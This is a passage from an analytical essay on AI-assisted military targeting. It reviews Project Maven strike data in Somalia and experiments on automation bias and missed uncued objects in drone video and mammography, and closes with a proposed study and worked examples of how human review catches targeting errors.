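The military's review does little to settle who the men were. Central Command called the claim of civilian deaths "not credible", apparently without contacting Barakat. An analyst had recommended adding a top-secret annex with any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command later told NPR it had no record of one. A pilot had reported secondary explosions that suggested weapons in the van, but the reviewers could not determine what had exploded. They also noted that photographs of the scene lacked metadata, the embedded record of when and where they were taken. In Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, Airwars found no requirement for metadata in 93 earlier requests for information that military reviewers had sent it. The Pentagon later opened a second review, but Shabibi says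 it never released the results.

### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi's investigation also compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes before and 153 after, and that the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes in which civilians were reported killed or injured rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

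The rise in strikes accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise in deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The rest came from a rise of about a third in deaths per strike. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007. The totals here probably cover a wider set of allegations, because the two minimums from the four years around Maven's arrival already add up to 104.

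The comparison cannot show that AI caused either part of the increase. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly lifted the requirement of near certainty that a strike in parts of Somalia would harm no civilians. A retired general who led US special operations in Africa at the time told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The military also let lower-level commanders approve strikes. The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used AI, and Maven's arrival in Somalia does not mean that operators used it. Kraus reports that the special operators there found the software useless at first and disconnected it, so it could not have led them into commission errors during that time. Kraus also reports that more than half its detections were wrong even after they began to find some value in it.

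Shabibi is right on the narrower point that the figures offer no evidence that Maven made strikes safer for civilians. They do not rule it out either, because nobody knows how many people would have died under the looser rules without Maven. Death counts also do not show what the operators saw, so they cannot distinguish civilians who died because the software mislabelled their car from those who died because it never marked them.

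## Why do operators miss what the machine does not flag?

Operators probably miss unflagged things mainly because a cue draws their attention to one place, and once they find what it marks, they have less reason to keep looking. Rare objects are easier to miss, and a reliable aid makes this worse because its users learn that unmarked parts of the picture are usually empty. An operator can therefore overlook a family beside a launcher without overtrusting the software. How often this happens is less certain, because experiments give different estimates of how much a cue reduces detection of unflagged objects.

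### How a correct cue can hide something else

The first effect of a box around a launcher is to draw the operator's eye, and the operator has only limited control over this. Mohindra, Spencer and Lambert changed something at the edge of a display and measured how quickly people detected a target. The change captured their attention even when the target was far more likely to appear somewhere else. People warned about this could suppress the effect but could not completely reverse it by quickly shifting their attention to the other side.

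The box may help only by attracting attention. In *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, Hulleman, Li and Wolfe drew yellow boxes around every item on a cluttered display and tracked people's eyes as they searched it. They concluded that the boxes drew people's attention to an item but did not help them process it. If so, the attention an operator gives the launcher is taken from other parts of the scene, which in a few seconds of video may include the wall where the family is walking.

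Finding the launcher also tends to end the search. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024), a dissertation on cues in headsets and other displays, describes a standard model in which a person checks objects one at a time and stops on finding the target. Suppose there are N objects, each check takes time t, and responding takes time a. An unaided search then takes a + tN/2 on average, because the person finds the target about halfway through. A perfect cue reduces this to a + t.

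The model also implies a harm that these formulas leave out. Suppose the video shows 20 objects worth checking, including the launcher and the family. An unaided operator who checks them in random order and stops at the launcher will come across the family first half the time. An operator who goes straight to the box and stops there will never come across the family. The cue removes the accidental discoveries that come with a slower search, though it doesn't make the operator any worse at recognising people. In this model, the cue does harm only if the operator stops early. If both operators checked all 20 objects, it would make no difference to whether they found the family.

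Real operators search less mechanically than this. They notice things in their peripheral vision and sometimes keep looking after they find something. But early stopping is a known problem in medicine. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), a US Army study, cites research in which conspicuous computer cues led diagnosticians to stop searching too soon, especially when abnormalities were rare. An analyst who has watched hundreds of vehicles with nobody near them is in a similar position.

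In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain both kinds of error mainly by where people direct their attention. They argue that people with several things to do shift attention from whatever the automation seems to be handling to their other tasks. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages them to check even less the next time. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. Skitka's students fit this account only partly, because those with the aid did no better at the tracking task than those without it.

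Operators also lose much less trust in the software over misses than over false alarms, because they are less likely to discover the misses. An operator who checks a false alarm sees that the software was wrong, but a miss leaves nothing on the screen to prompt a check.

### A hidden weapon beside a tank

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) reports the experiment closest to the launcher scene. Eight civilians and eight military personnel searched hilly terrain, shown on the walls of a virtual-reality room, for tanks, soldiers and land mines. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, and turned into a lock-on symbol once the target was in view. The arrow was always accurate but never pointed to a soldier.

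In one in ten trials, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which the display never cued. The researchers told participants that reporting it took precedence over the ordinary targets, and they made it stand out more from the background. It always appeared near a tank or a soldier. Participants found it 72% of the time beside an uncued soldier but only 53% of the time beside a cued tank. They found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. Civilian and military participants showed the same pattern.

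That gap of 19 percentage points may overstate the arrow's effect. The cued target was always a tank and the uncued one always a soldier, so some of the difference may come from how easy each was to see. Participants could also report only one object per trial, so anyone who reported the tank first could not then report the device. A drone operator can keep looking after finding the launcher, at least until the weapon is released.

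The experiment is better evidence that people can miss something even after being told it is important. Participants failed to report the highest-priority object in more than a quarter of trials even when it appeared beside an uncued soldier. The researchers had placed it where it was likely to come into view as participants searched for the expected target, so many of those who missed it probably had it in front of them.

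Oren Griffiths, a cognitive neuroscientist at Flinders University in Australia, calls these "looked but didn't see" errors in iTnews' *Defence paints up 'looked but didn't see' errors for augmented reality combatants*. He says that people who miss a target are just as likely to have looked at it as people who see it. If he is right, a recording of an operator's eye movements could show that the operator looked at the family, but not that the operator noticed them.

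### Experiments that found smaller costs

Later experiments have found smaller drawbacks to cueing, or none that the researchers could detect. Warden ran three experiments, one on a desktop screen, one in an augmented-reality headset and one in virtual reality. Participants looked for a routine target, which the display sometimes cued, and for a rarer and more important one, which it never did. In all three, they missed the important target somewhat more often when the display cued the routine one.

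When Warden pooled the results, the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from about one percentage point fewer misses with a cue to ten points more. That range includes no effect and a moderate one, but not a gap of 19 points. Warden points out that important targets appeared in so few trials that the experiments could have failed to detect a real effect.

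The Army study came closer to testing whether operators miss civilians. Forty soldiers guarded a virtual checkpoint and used an approaching figure's camouflage to judge whether he was a friend or an enemy. They also had to report a civilian who appeared in one of four nearby windows. In some blocks of trials, the software highlighted the approaching figure with a box or a soft glow, and in others it highlighted nobody. Both kinds of highlighting had at most a minimal effect on how well the soldiers kept track of the windows.

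The set-up may explain why. The soldiers knew that a civilian could appear in any trial and had a button for reporting one, so looking for civilians was part of the job. The highlighting was also visibly unreliable, since it marked about a third of the other civilians walking around the scene. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people noticed an unexpected target beside a cued object more often when the cues were only partly reliable. Users may keep looking around when an aid makes obvious mistakes. If so, improving targeting software could make operators less likely to notice what it still fails to flag.

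Cues do help people with the objects they mark. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson had 28 soldiers detect and identify simulated people, with and without an aid that marked some of them. The aid improved detection, especially at night, and the soldiers identified cued people more accurately than uncued ones. The difference in identification could come from extra attention to the cued people or from reduced attention to the uncued ones. Still, a family that the software marks is probably easier to notice than it would be on a plain video feed, particularly in the dark.

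### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The most direct evidence that experts treat the absence of a flag as information comes from breast screening. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, asked 20 professional readers of breast X-rays to decide which of 60 women, half of whom had cancer, needed further tests. The readers could see the areas that software had marked as suspicious, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many cancers that the software had missed. The readers did so badly that the researchers gave the same X-rays, without the software's marks, to 19 other readers.

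| What the software did with the cancer | Readers with the software who recalled the woman | Readers without it who recalled her |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably undetectable on an X-ray. Some of the experienced readers could not see them even with a magnifying glass and after being shown the location. Without those six, readers with the software recalled 33% of the women with unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%. Four of the six came from the unmarked group, so this comparison is based on only five cancers.

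The researchers also could not assign the readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The unaided readers recalled more of the healthy women as well, 14% against 10%, and more of the women whose cancers the software had marked correctly. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the unaided readers may simply have been more inclined to recall any woman.

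A general readiness to recall would probably not explain the whole result. The gap between the groups was 25 points for unmarked cancers and nine for correctly marked ones, so roughly 16 points remain after allowing for it. The unaided group also does not look more expert by qualification, since six of its 19 members were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 who had the software.

The absence of marks may have led readers to search an X-ray less thoroughly, or to decide that an abnormality they had seen was harmless. Alberdi and colleagues thought both might have happened. The instructions favour the second explanation, since readers were supposed to study the X-rays in the usual way before looking at the software's output. An operator makes the same mistake when he glimpses figures by a wall and takes them for shadows because the software has not flagged them.

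An aid's reputation can change the standard that experts apply. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 expert analysts of radar images with target-recognition software of varying reliability. With more reliable software, the analysts found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. The software's reliability changed how readily they called something a target, but not how well they could tell targets from everything else. The mammography readers may have shifted in the opposite direction, becoming less ready to call something a cancer when the software showed nothing.

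The readers had good reason to rely on the absence of marks. They knew the software from an earlier trial, in which it had marked most X-rays, including those of most healthy women, so an unmarked X-ray was unusual and reassuring. Each set of 60 cases in that trial contained six to 11 unmarked healthy cases and only one or two unmarked cancers, so the chance that an unmarked case was cancer was at most one in four. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, which raised the chance to one in three, and nobody had told the readers.

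The software missed about a third of the cancers in the earlier trial and two-thirds in the new cases. Ten readers answered a questionnaire comparing the two sets of cases. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers in both, and five found its marks more useful in the new cases because fewer of them were distracting.

In the earlier trial, with 50 readers, the software made no significant difference to average accuracy. But when Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman tended to make better decisions with the software. The absence of marks seems to have reassured them, correctly in those cases. An average can therefore hide omission errors, because relying on the absence of marks makes readers miss some cancers but also spares some healthy women unnecessary tests.

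Newer medical studies do not necessarily fill this gap. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct first answer in about 7% of cases. Comparing each expert with their own earlier answers avoids the main weakness of the mammography study. But the AI always gave an estimate, so the experiment could measure only commission errors. The same design would test omission much better if the AI sometimes marked nothing.

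### Overlooked or misidentified?

Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties in US operations for the research organisation CNA, treats misidentified civilians and unnoticed ones as separate problems. Official records probably understate deaths of the second kind, because forces that never saw a family may not learn of the deaths unless relatives, journalists or monitoring groups report them. When forces mistake a driver for a fighter, they at least know that they killed someone. A count of either kind would also include mistakes that had nothing to do with software.

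The US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 involved errors of both commission and omission. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had followed a white Toyota for hours, believing that its driver was preparing an attack for the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and that November blamed errors in carrying it out, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. He also said that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer who wasn't looking for one could easily have missed the child in real time.

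The published findings do not attribute the mistake to an AI cue. People misidentified Ahmadi themselves, and their belief about the car may have narrowed their attention much as a box on the screen would have. Reviewers who knew that children had died had reason to search the video for them, so we cannot infer from their finding how many observers without that knowledge would have spotted the child. The finding does show that the evidence was on the screen and that people can miss it without being misled by a machine. Human observers also missed the van at Barisha.

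An aid causes only the misses that would not have happened without it. Three of the experiments allow a rough estimate of the share of misses it caused. The mammography figures leave out the six cancers that were probably undetectable, and the baseline for the nuclear device comes from trials in which the soldier was not cued.

| What people had to find | Missed with an aid or cue | Missed without it | Share of the misses due to the aid |
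|---|---|---|---|
| Events on Skitka's gauges and map | 41% | 3% | 93% |
| Nuclear device near another target | 47% | 28% | 40% |
| Unmarked cancers | 67% | 46% | 31% |

The designs differ too much for an exact comparison, but the order makes sense. Almost anyone can read a gauge, so a person who misses one has probably stopped checking. Many people miss a faint cancer or a camouflaged object even when they look carefully, so the aid accounts for a smaller share of those misses. Drone video of people in the shade of a wall is probably more like the X-rays than the gauges. If so, operators would have overlooked many of the civilians they miss beside a boxed target even without the box.

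## Do military personnel over-trust AI targeting advice?

Experiments so far do not show that military personnel generally defer to AI. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than comparable civilians, and Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike based on information from a machine than from a human officer. Australian officer cadets made about equally good decisions whatever the software's labels showed. But none of these studies reproduced a long shift with software that is nearly always right, and they provide almost no evidence about omission errors.

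### Friend or enemy aircraft

The West Point study reused a test from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with parts of the aircraft obscured and ten or seven seconds to answer.

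After participants gave a first answer, an adviser recommended "friend" or "enemy", and they could keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still going through testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right.

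Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, and their results fit that. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. But these figures include changes towards the right answer as well as the wrong one, so they don't show how much of the reliance was excessive. The estimate for people with the most background is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents fully answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

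For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted errors in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
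|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the analysed trials, including those where the AI was right. The predicted rates in the last row cover only the trials with wrong advice, about half the total, so they are roughly twice as high. They come from a statistical model that also allows for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The last row is more relevant to an operator facing a wrong cue.

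The cadets made fewer commission errors on both measures, but the study cannot show that military training was the reason. They took the test three years later than the public, after AI tools had become much more familiar. More of them were men, and more had studied science or engineering. They were also much better at the task, answering 77% correctly during practice against 52% for the public. On a question with two possible answers, 52% is little better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system described as well tested.

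### Why keeping an answer need not mean distrust

Participants may keep an answer because they are confident in it, whatever they think of the adviser. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges this, and its other results suggest that the cadets had no particular objection to algorithms, since they changed their answers almost exactly as often after AI advice as after advice from a human analyst. But they switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser's testing as extensive.

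The 45% figure has another problem. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or roughly 258, so 229 "rejections" would mean that cadets turned down almost nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The study describes the 516 as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and 44% of those rounds came with AI advice. That would make about 519 rounds with advice in total, and the advice would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of them.

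The 229 must include cadets who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and had nothing to change, unless the table also includes the harder rounds, which the study says it left out. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, about 200 of the 229 were cases like this. They were probably less accurate with a time limit, so more of the 229 may have been real rejections, but the 45% is not a sound estimate of how often people refuse correct advice.

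The same problem would make the error rates too low, because a participant who was already wrong when the AI agreed could not count as having followed bad advice. If practice scores are a fair guide to first answers, cadets switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about 10% of the time, and members of the public about 35%. The cadets still did better, but the AI's wrong advice looks more persuasive than the headline 3.9% suggests.

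The test also made participants commit to a judgment before they saw the advice, an advantage that operators often lack. An operator reviewing a nominated target usually sees the label and the picture together and may never form an independent opinion.

### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026) comes closer to real targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, and his colleagues Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of a decision-support system in military use, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey in which participants assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts.

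Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the AI system. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

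This is good evidence against the idea that military personnel trust a recommendation more because a machine made it, but weaker evidence that they would catch a wrong one. Suppose officers approve 70 of 100 targets recommended by a human and 60 of 100 recommended by a machine. The lower approval rate shows that they are warier of the machine, but not whether they looked for evidence against any of the 60 recommendations they approved.

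A lower approval rate amounts to algorithm aversion, in the sense of rejecting correct advice, only if the machine was right, or at least as reliable as the officers. People who doubt new software have good reason to be more cautious when many civilians could die.

The finding about detail is also less reassuring than the study's abstract suggests. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract's conclusion that explanations promote "more thoughtful evaluations of algorithmic recommendations". It is an improvement if participants approved more strikes because they could now check the evidence, but if the extra detail only made the system more convincing, it would also make a wrong label easier to accept, which is the danger that Romeo and Conti found in their review of explainable AI.

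### Labels that made no measurable difference

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a study for the Australian Army, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had officer cadets decide whether to shoot. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, an unknown person appeared and produced a weapon, a camera or a phone. The clips carried correct labels, wrong labels or none. When the labels made no difference to the first 54 cadets, the researchers darkened and blurred the footage and tested another 27.

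| Share of correct decisions | Correct label | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video, 54 cadets | 78.6% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Dark, blurred video, 27 cadets | 69.4% | 72.2% | 66.7% |

(The Australian report presents these as results for one of its two series of clips, but they average out to its totals for both.)

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant, and with blurred video the cadets did best when the labels were wrong. However, the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Even if we treat every decision as independent, the gap between correct and wrong labels has a margin of error of about eight percentage points for the clear video and 12 for the blurred one.

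The cadets' most common mistake was to shoot someone holding a camera, which had an unusual shape. The researchers used a model to estimate that cadets made the right decision only 32% of the time when the video was clear, the label was wrong, and the person holding the camera wore military clothing. A correct label did not improve that estimate. So most of these errors were not commission errors, because the cadets misread the object themselves, even when the software labeled it correctly.

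Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot. They report that, with clear video, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. Half the clips called for each decision, so the overall rate should have been 82.5%, but it was 77.6%. The percentages fit the rest of the data if they instead mean that cadets were right 96.1% of the times they held fire and 68.9% of the times they shot, which would mean they shot too readily.

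Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, offer two reasons why the same cadets ignored the labels. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes over second-hand information. Many cadets also reported that they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. Still, cadets reported that a wrong label had hurt their decision in 34% of cases with clear video and 45% with blurred video.

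### Can surveys settle the question?

Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical writers often assume, without evidence, that people will rubber-stamp AI recommendations, and that these writers overlook algorithm aversion. He thinks aversion is especially likely in targeting because people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. He also calls *Black Box Warfare* a single study with clear limitations. He is right that results from cockpits and hospitals do not establish what soldiers do, and current evidence does not show that military personnel defer automatically. However, experiments in which people reversed simulated kill decisions on an AI's advice suggest that high stakes alone do not prevent deference.

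The main objection to relying on these surveys is that they leave out the pressure, repetition and workload of operations. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues make this point about their own study, in which the cadets had plenty of time, felt little urgency and finished before they could get tired. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. Earlier reviews found that time pressure and workload increase over-reliance, so the surveys probably understate how much personnel would over-rely on AI advice in operations.

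Shereshevsky's other argument in the same essay strengthens this objection. He worries that decision-support systems will produce far more lawful targets than armies could once attack, and gives the example of a human process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. One person reviewing 50 targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each. Officers who weigh a single recommendation carefully in a survey might not weigh the fortieth of the day as carefully.

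The software's accuracy may matter even more than the pace. In both the West Point and Australian studies, the software was deliberately wrong in about half the cases where it gave advice, so that researchers could compare the effects of good and bad advice. When there are only two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than guessing, so people lose nothing by ignoring it. The aid that Skitka's students used was right on about 94% of events. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets in Australia could see the software's mistakes and adjusted to them, whereas an operator who has just approved 200 correct nominations has learned to trust the software.

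Surveys also give respondents a choice that real software may already have narrowed. War on the Rocks (2026) describes systems that filter out the alternatives and show a commander one "best" target. Even a commander as sceptical as the Israeli personnel may then have nothing to compare the recommendation with.

Evidence from operations is no more conclusive. Press reports that Israeli officers spent only seconds on each target from Lavender have become the standard example of rubber-stamping. *What is Human in Judgment?* says that account is probably wrong and attributes how officers used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the approvals reflected policy more than an individual tendency to trust machines. Either way, officers would have approved a wrong target without much checking, but retraining them would help only if the problem were their own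 over-trust.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. As in the breast-screening study, people can say they distrust software and still rely on it too much. They may approve fewer of the targets it recommends in a survey, but check its advice less and less as it keeps being right. The surveys mostly measure people's first reaction to a machine, while the concern about operations is how people behave after months of using one.

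### The missing test of omission

*What is Human in Judgment?* states that its design could not test omission errors. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, and in rounds without advice they moved straight on. The screen showed only the aircraft they had to judge, so they could not overlook it.

The Australian study included clips without labels, but these do not test errors of omission either. The labels were switched off entirely, so cadets had no reason to think the software had searched the scene and found nothing. Each clip contained one unknown person, in plain view, and none showed an unlabelled civilian near a labelled gunman.

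Neither the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions a civilian whom the system failed to flag. The scenarios included collateral damage, so participants were presumably reacting to harm they knew about. Their caution is encouraging, but operators cannot be cautious about civilians whom neither they nor the software have noticed.

The closest test with soldiers is the US Army checkpoint experiment, but its participants had orders to watch for civilians and were not approving strikes.

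A better experiment would have serving targeting staff each review 100 nominated targets on video, approving, rejecting or delaying each strike. Civilians would be visible in a fair number of the videos, and in four of these the software would leave them unmarked. Other trained staff, with unlimited time and no software, would first confirm that those civilians could be found. In another four videos, the software would mislabel the target, so that the researchers could compare the two kinds of error in the same people.

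The researchers would assign participants at random to three versions of the screen:

| What the screen shows | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Plain video, with no boxes | How many civilians people miss without software |
| A box around the target only | Whether the box draws attention away from civilians |
| A box around the target and marks on most civilians | Whether people also treat an unmarked area as empty |

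A "delay" button would let participants report anything that worried them. The researchers should not ask after every video how many civilians it showed, because participants would learn to look for them. Eye tracking could show whether participants who missed a civilian had looked in that direction.

The study could be fairly small. If participants missed 30% of the civilians on plain video and 45% with the software, about 160 observations per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. If each person reviewed four unmarked cases, each version would need at least 40 people, and somewhat more because one person's results tend to resemble each other. Running half the sessions under a tight time limit would double the number of people needed, but it would also test the main objection to the existing surveys.

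## Which errors can a person approving a target catch?

A person approving a target can catch a wrong label if the material in front of them contradicts it. They can also catch an unmarked civilian who is in view, but only if they search without being prompted. They cannot catch an error that leaves no trace in that material. They review only the objects that the software nominates, so they cannot add any that it missed.

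Kahn and colleagues concluded from their case studies that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents. Witnesses gave Congress a similar warning in September 2026, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Since no safeguard prevents every accident, it is more useful to know which errors human review misses.

### Five cases

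| What has gone wrong | Can the reviewer catch it? |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong, and something on the reviewer's screen contradicts it | Yes, by checking |
| The label is wrong, and the reviewer can check it only against the source that produced it | No |
| Civilians are in view, but the software has not marked them | Only by unprompted search |
| Civilians are out of the sensor's view, or arrive after the review | Not from that material |
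| The software never nominated the object | No, because it never reaches review |

The bus labelled "missile launcher" is the easiest of these errors to catch. The reviewer knows from the label where to look and what to test, and can see the windows. Sometimes a reviewer has to collect the contrary evidence. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes an attack helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. The crew had no need to attack immediately, so they moved to look from another angle and saw that the two were children. No software was involved, but the case shows that a new view can reveal a mistake that a longer look from the same angle might have missed.

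Whether a reviewer can catch an error depends on the reviewer's sources as much as on the error. When the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the bomber's crew had an outdated map and believed that the building was a Yugoslav supply directorate, according to *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), a law article co-written by the journalist Azmat Khan. (China and Serbia reject this explanation.) A reviewer who checked the target against the same map would have found no discrepancy, but a newer map or someone who knew the neighbourhood could have exposed the mistake.

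The family walking along the wall is harder to catch than the bus, although both are in plain view, because nothing directs the reviewer to that part of the screen. Human analysts miss people like this even without software. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, examined 1,311 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. In many cases, civilians were visible in the surveillance footage, but analysts did not notice them or nobody mentioned them in the pre-strike messages.

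Software can add false reassurance, as it may have done with the unmarked X-rays. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a presentation on nuclear safety reviews, Stein (2026) warns that when an AI system flags nothing, reviewers treat this as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when the system is just unable to detect the problem.

Other civilians never appear in the material the reviewer sees. Khan found that aerial video often does not show people inside buildings, under trees or beneath the covers that shade cars and market stalls. Some civilians enter the target area when the weapon is already on its way. In more than half of the cases that the military accepted as credible, one or two civilians died this way. Lewis and Ilachinski report that drone operators often zoomed in just before an attack, which made it harder to notice anyone approaching. In Afghanistan, some operators learned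 to switch to a wider view before deciding. This helps with people who are already close, but an approval cannot take account of someone who appears after it.

A new decision to fire gives a reviewer a new chance to look. *"Mistakes" in War* also describes another 1999 attack, in which a NATO pilot released a bomb at a railway bridge in Serbia without knowing that a train was about to cross. The bomb hit the train and left the bridge standing. The pilot then released a second bomb, which also hit the train. A reviewer could not have seen a train on the bridge before the first release, but might have seen it before the second.

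A reviewer cannot examine an object that the software never nominates. If a hostile vehicle drives under a camera and the software doesn't flag it, the person approving other targets makes no error of omission, because the vehicle was not in the material they reviewed. If anyone made that error, it was whoever had the video and relied on the software to search it.

### What review does to 1,000 objects

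An example with invented numbers shows what a good reviewer can and cannot do. Software scans 1,000 vehicles and buildings, 50 of which are hostile. It nominates 40 of the 50 and, by mistake, 19 of the other 950, so the reviewer sees 59 objects.

Suppose the reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong nominations and accepts all the correct ones. On average, that stops 11.4 wrong attacks and lets 7.6 through. The share of correct targets rises from 68% of nominations to 84% of approvals. But even a reviewer who rejected all 19 wrong nominations would not catch the 10 hostile objects that the software missed.

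The designers could set a stricter threshold, so that the software nominates only objects with higher confidence scores. Suppose it then nominates 30 hostile objects and five that are not hostile.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects nominated, of 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Other objects nominated, of 950 | 19 | 5 |
| Wrong nominations the reviewer stops | 11.4 | 3 |
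| Wrong nominations the reviewer approves | 7.6 | 2 |
| Hostile objects that nobody reviews | 10 | 20 |

The stricter threshold spares 5.6 objects from wrongful attack but leaves 10 more hostile vehicles undetected. Someone concerned mainly with civilians would probably choose it. A commander who expects those 10 vehicles to open fire might prefer the looser threshold and rely on the reviewer to catch the extra mistakes.

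How well that choice works depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer approves everything, the looser threshold leads to 19 wrongful attacks and the stricter one to five. Even a diligent reviewer lets 7.6 through under the looser threshold. In this example, tightening the threshold prevents more wrongful attacks than a fairly good reviewer does, but it also misses more of the enemy. Before a military loosens its threshold because "a human reviews every target", it should measure how many wrong nominations that human stops.

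The example also optimistically assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct nomination. A reviewer who rejected one in ten of them would miss another four hostile objects. Lauren Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, and notes that intervention can do harm. The US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely. Doubting the computer usually does less harm in targeting, where an operator can often take another look at a parked vehicle before deciding.

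### When the software looks for civilians

The error most likely to kill a civilian is a false alarm in software that looks for targets and a miss in software that looks for civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software of the second kind, which would watch the area around a target and alert the operator if anyone else appeared. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a related tool that the US Air Force already uses, a Palantir application that can search reports, photographs and other files for signs of civilians.

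Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers receive 100 nominated sites, all of them valid military targets. Civilians are present at 20 of the sites, and the software marks them at 16. A reviewer who checks only the target labels will find all 100 correct and miss the civilians at the other four sites. A reviewer who also searches the surroundings, and spots unmarked civilians half the time, will find them at two of those four.

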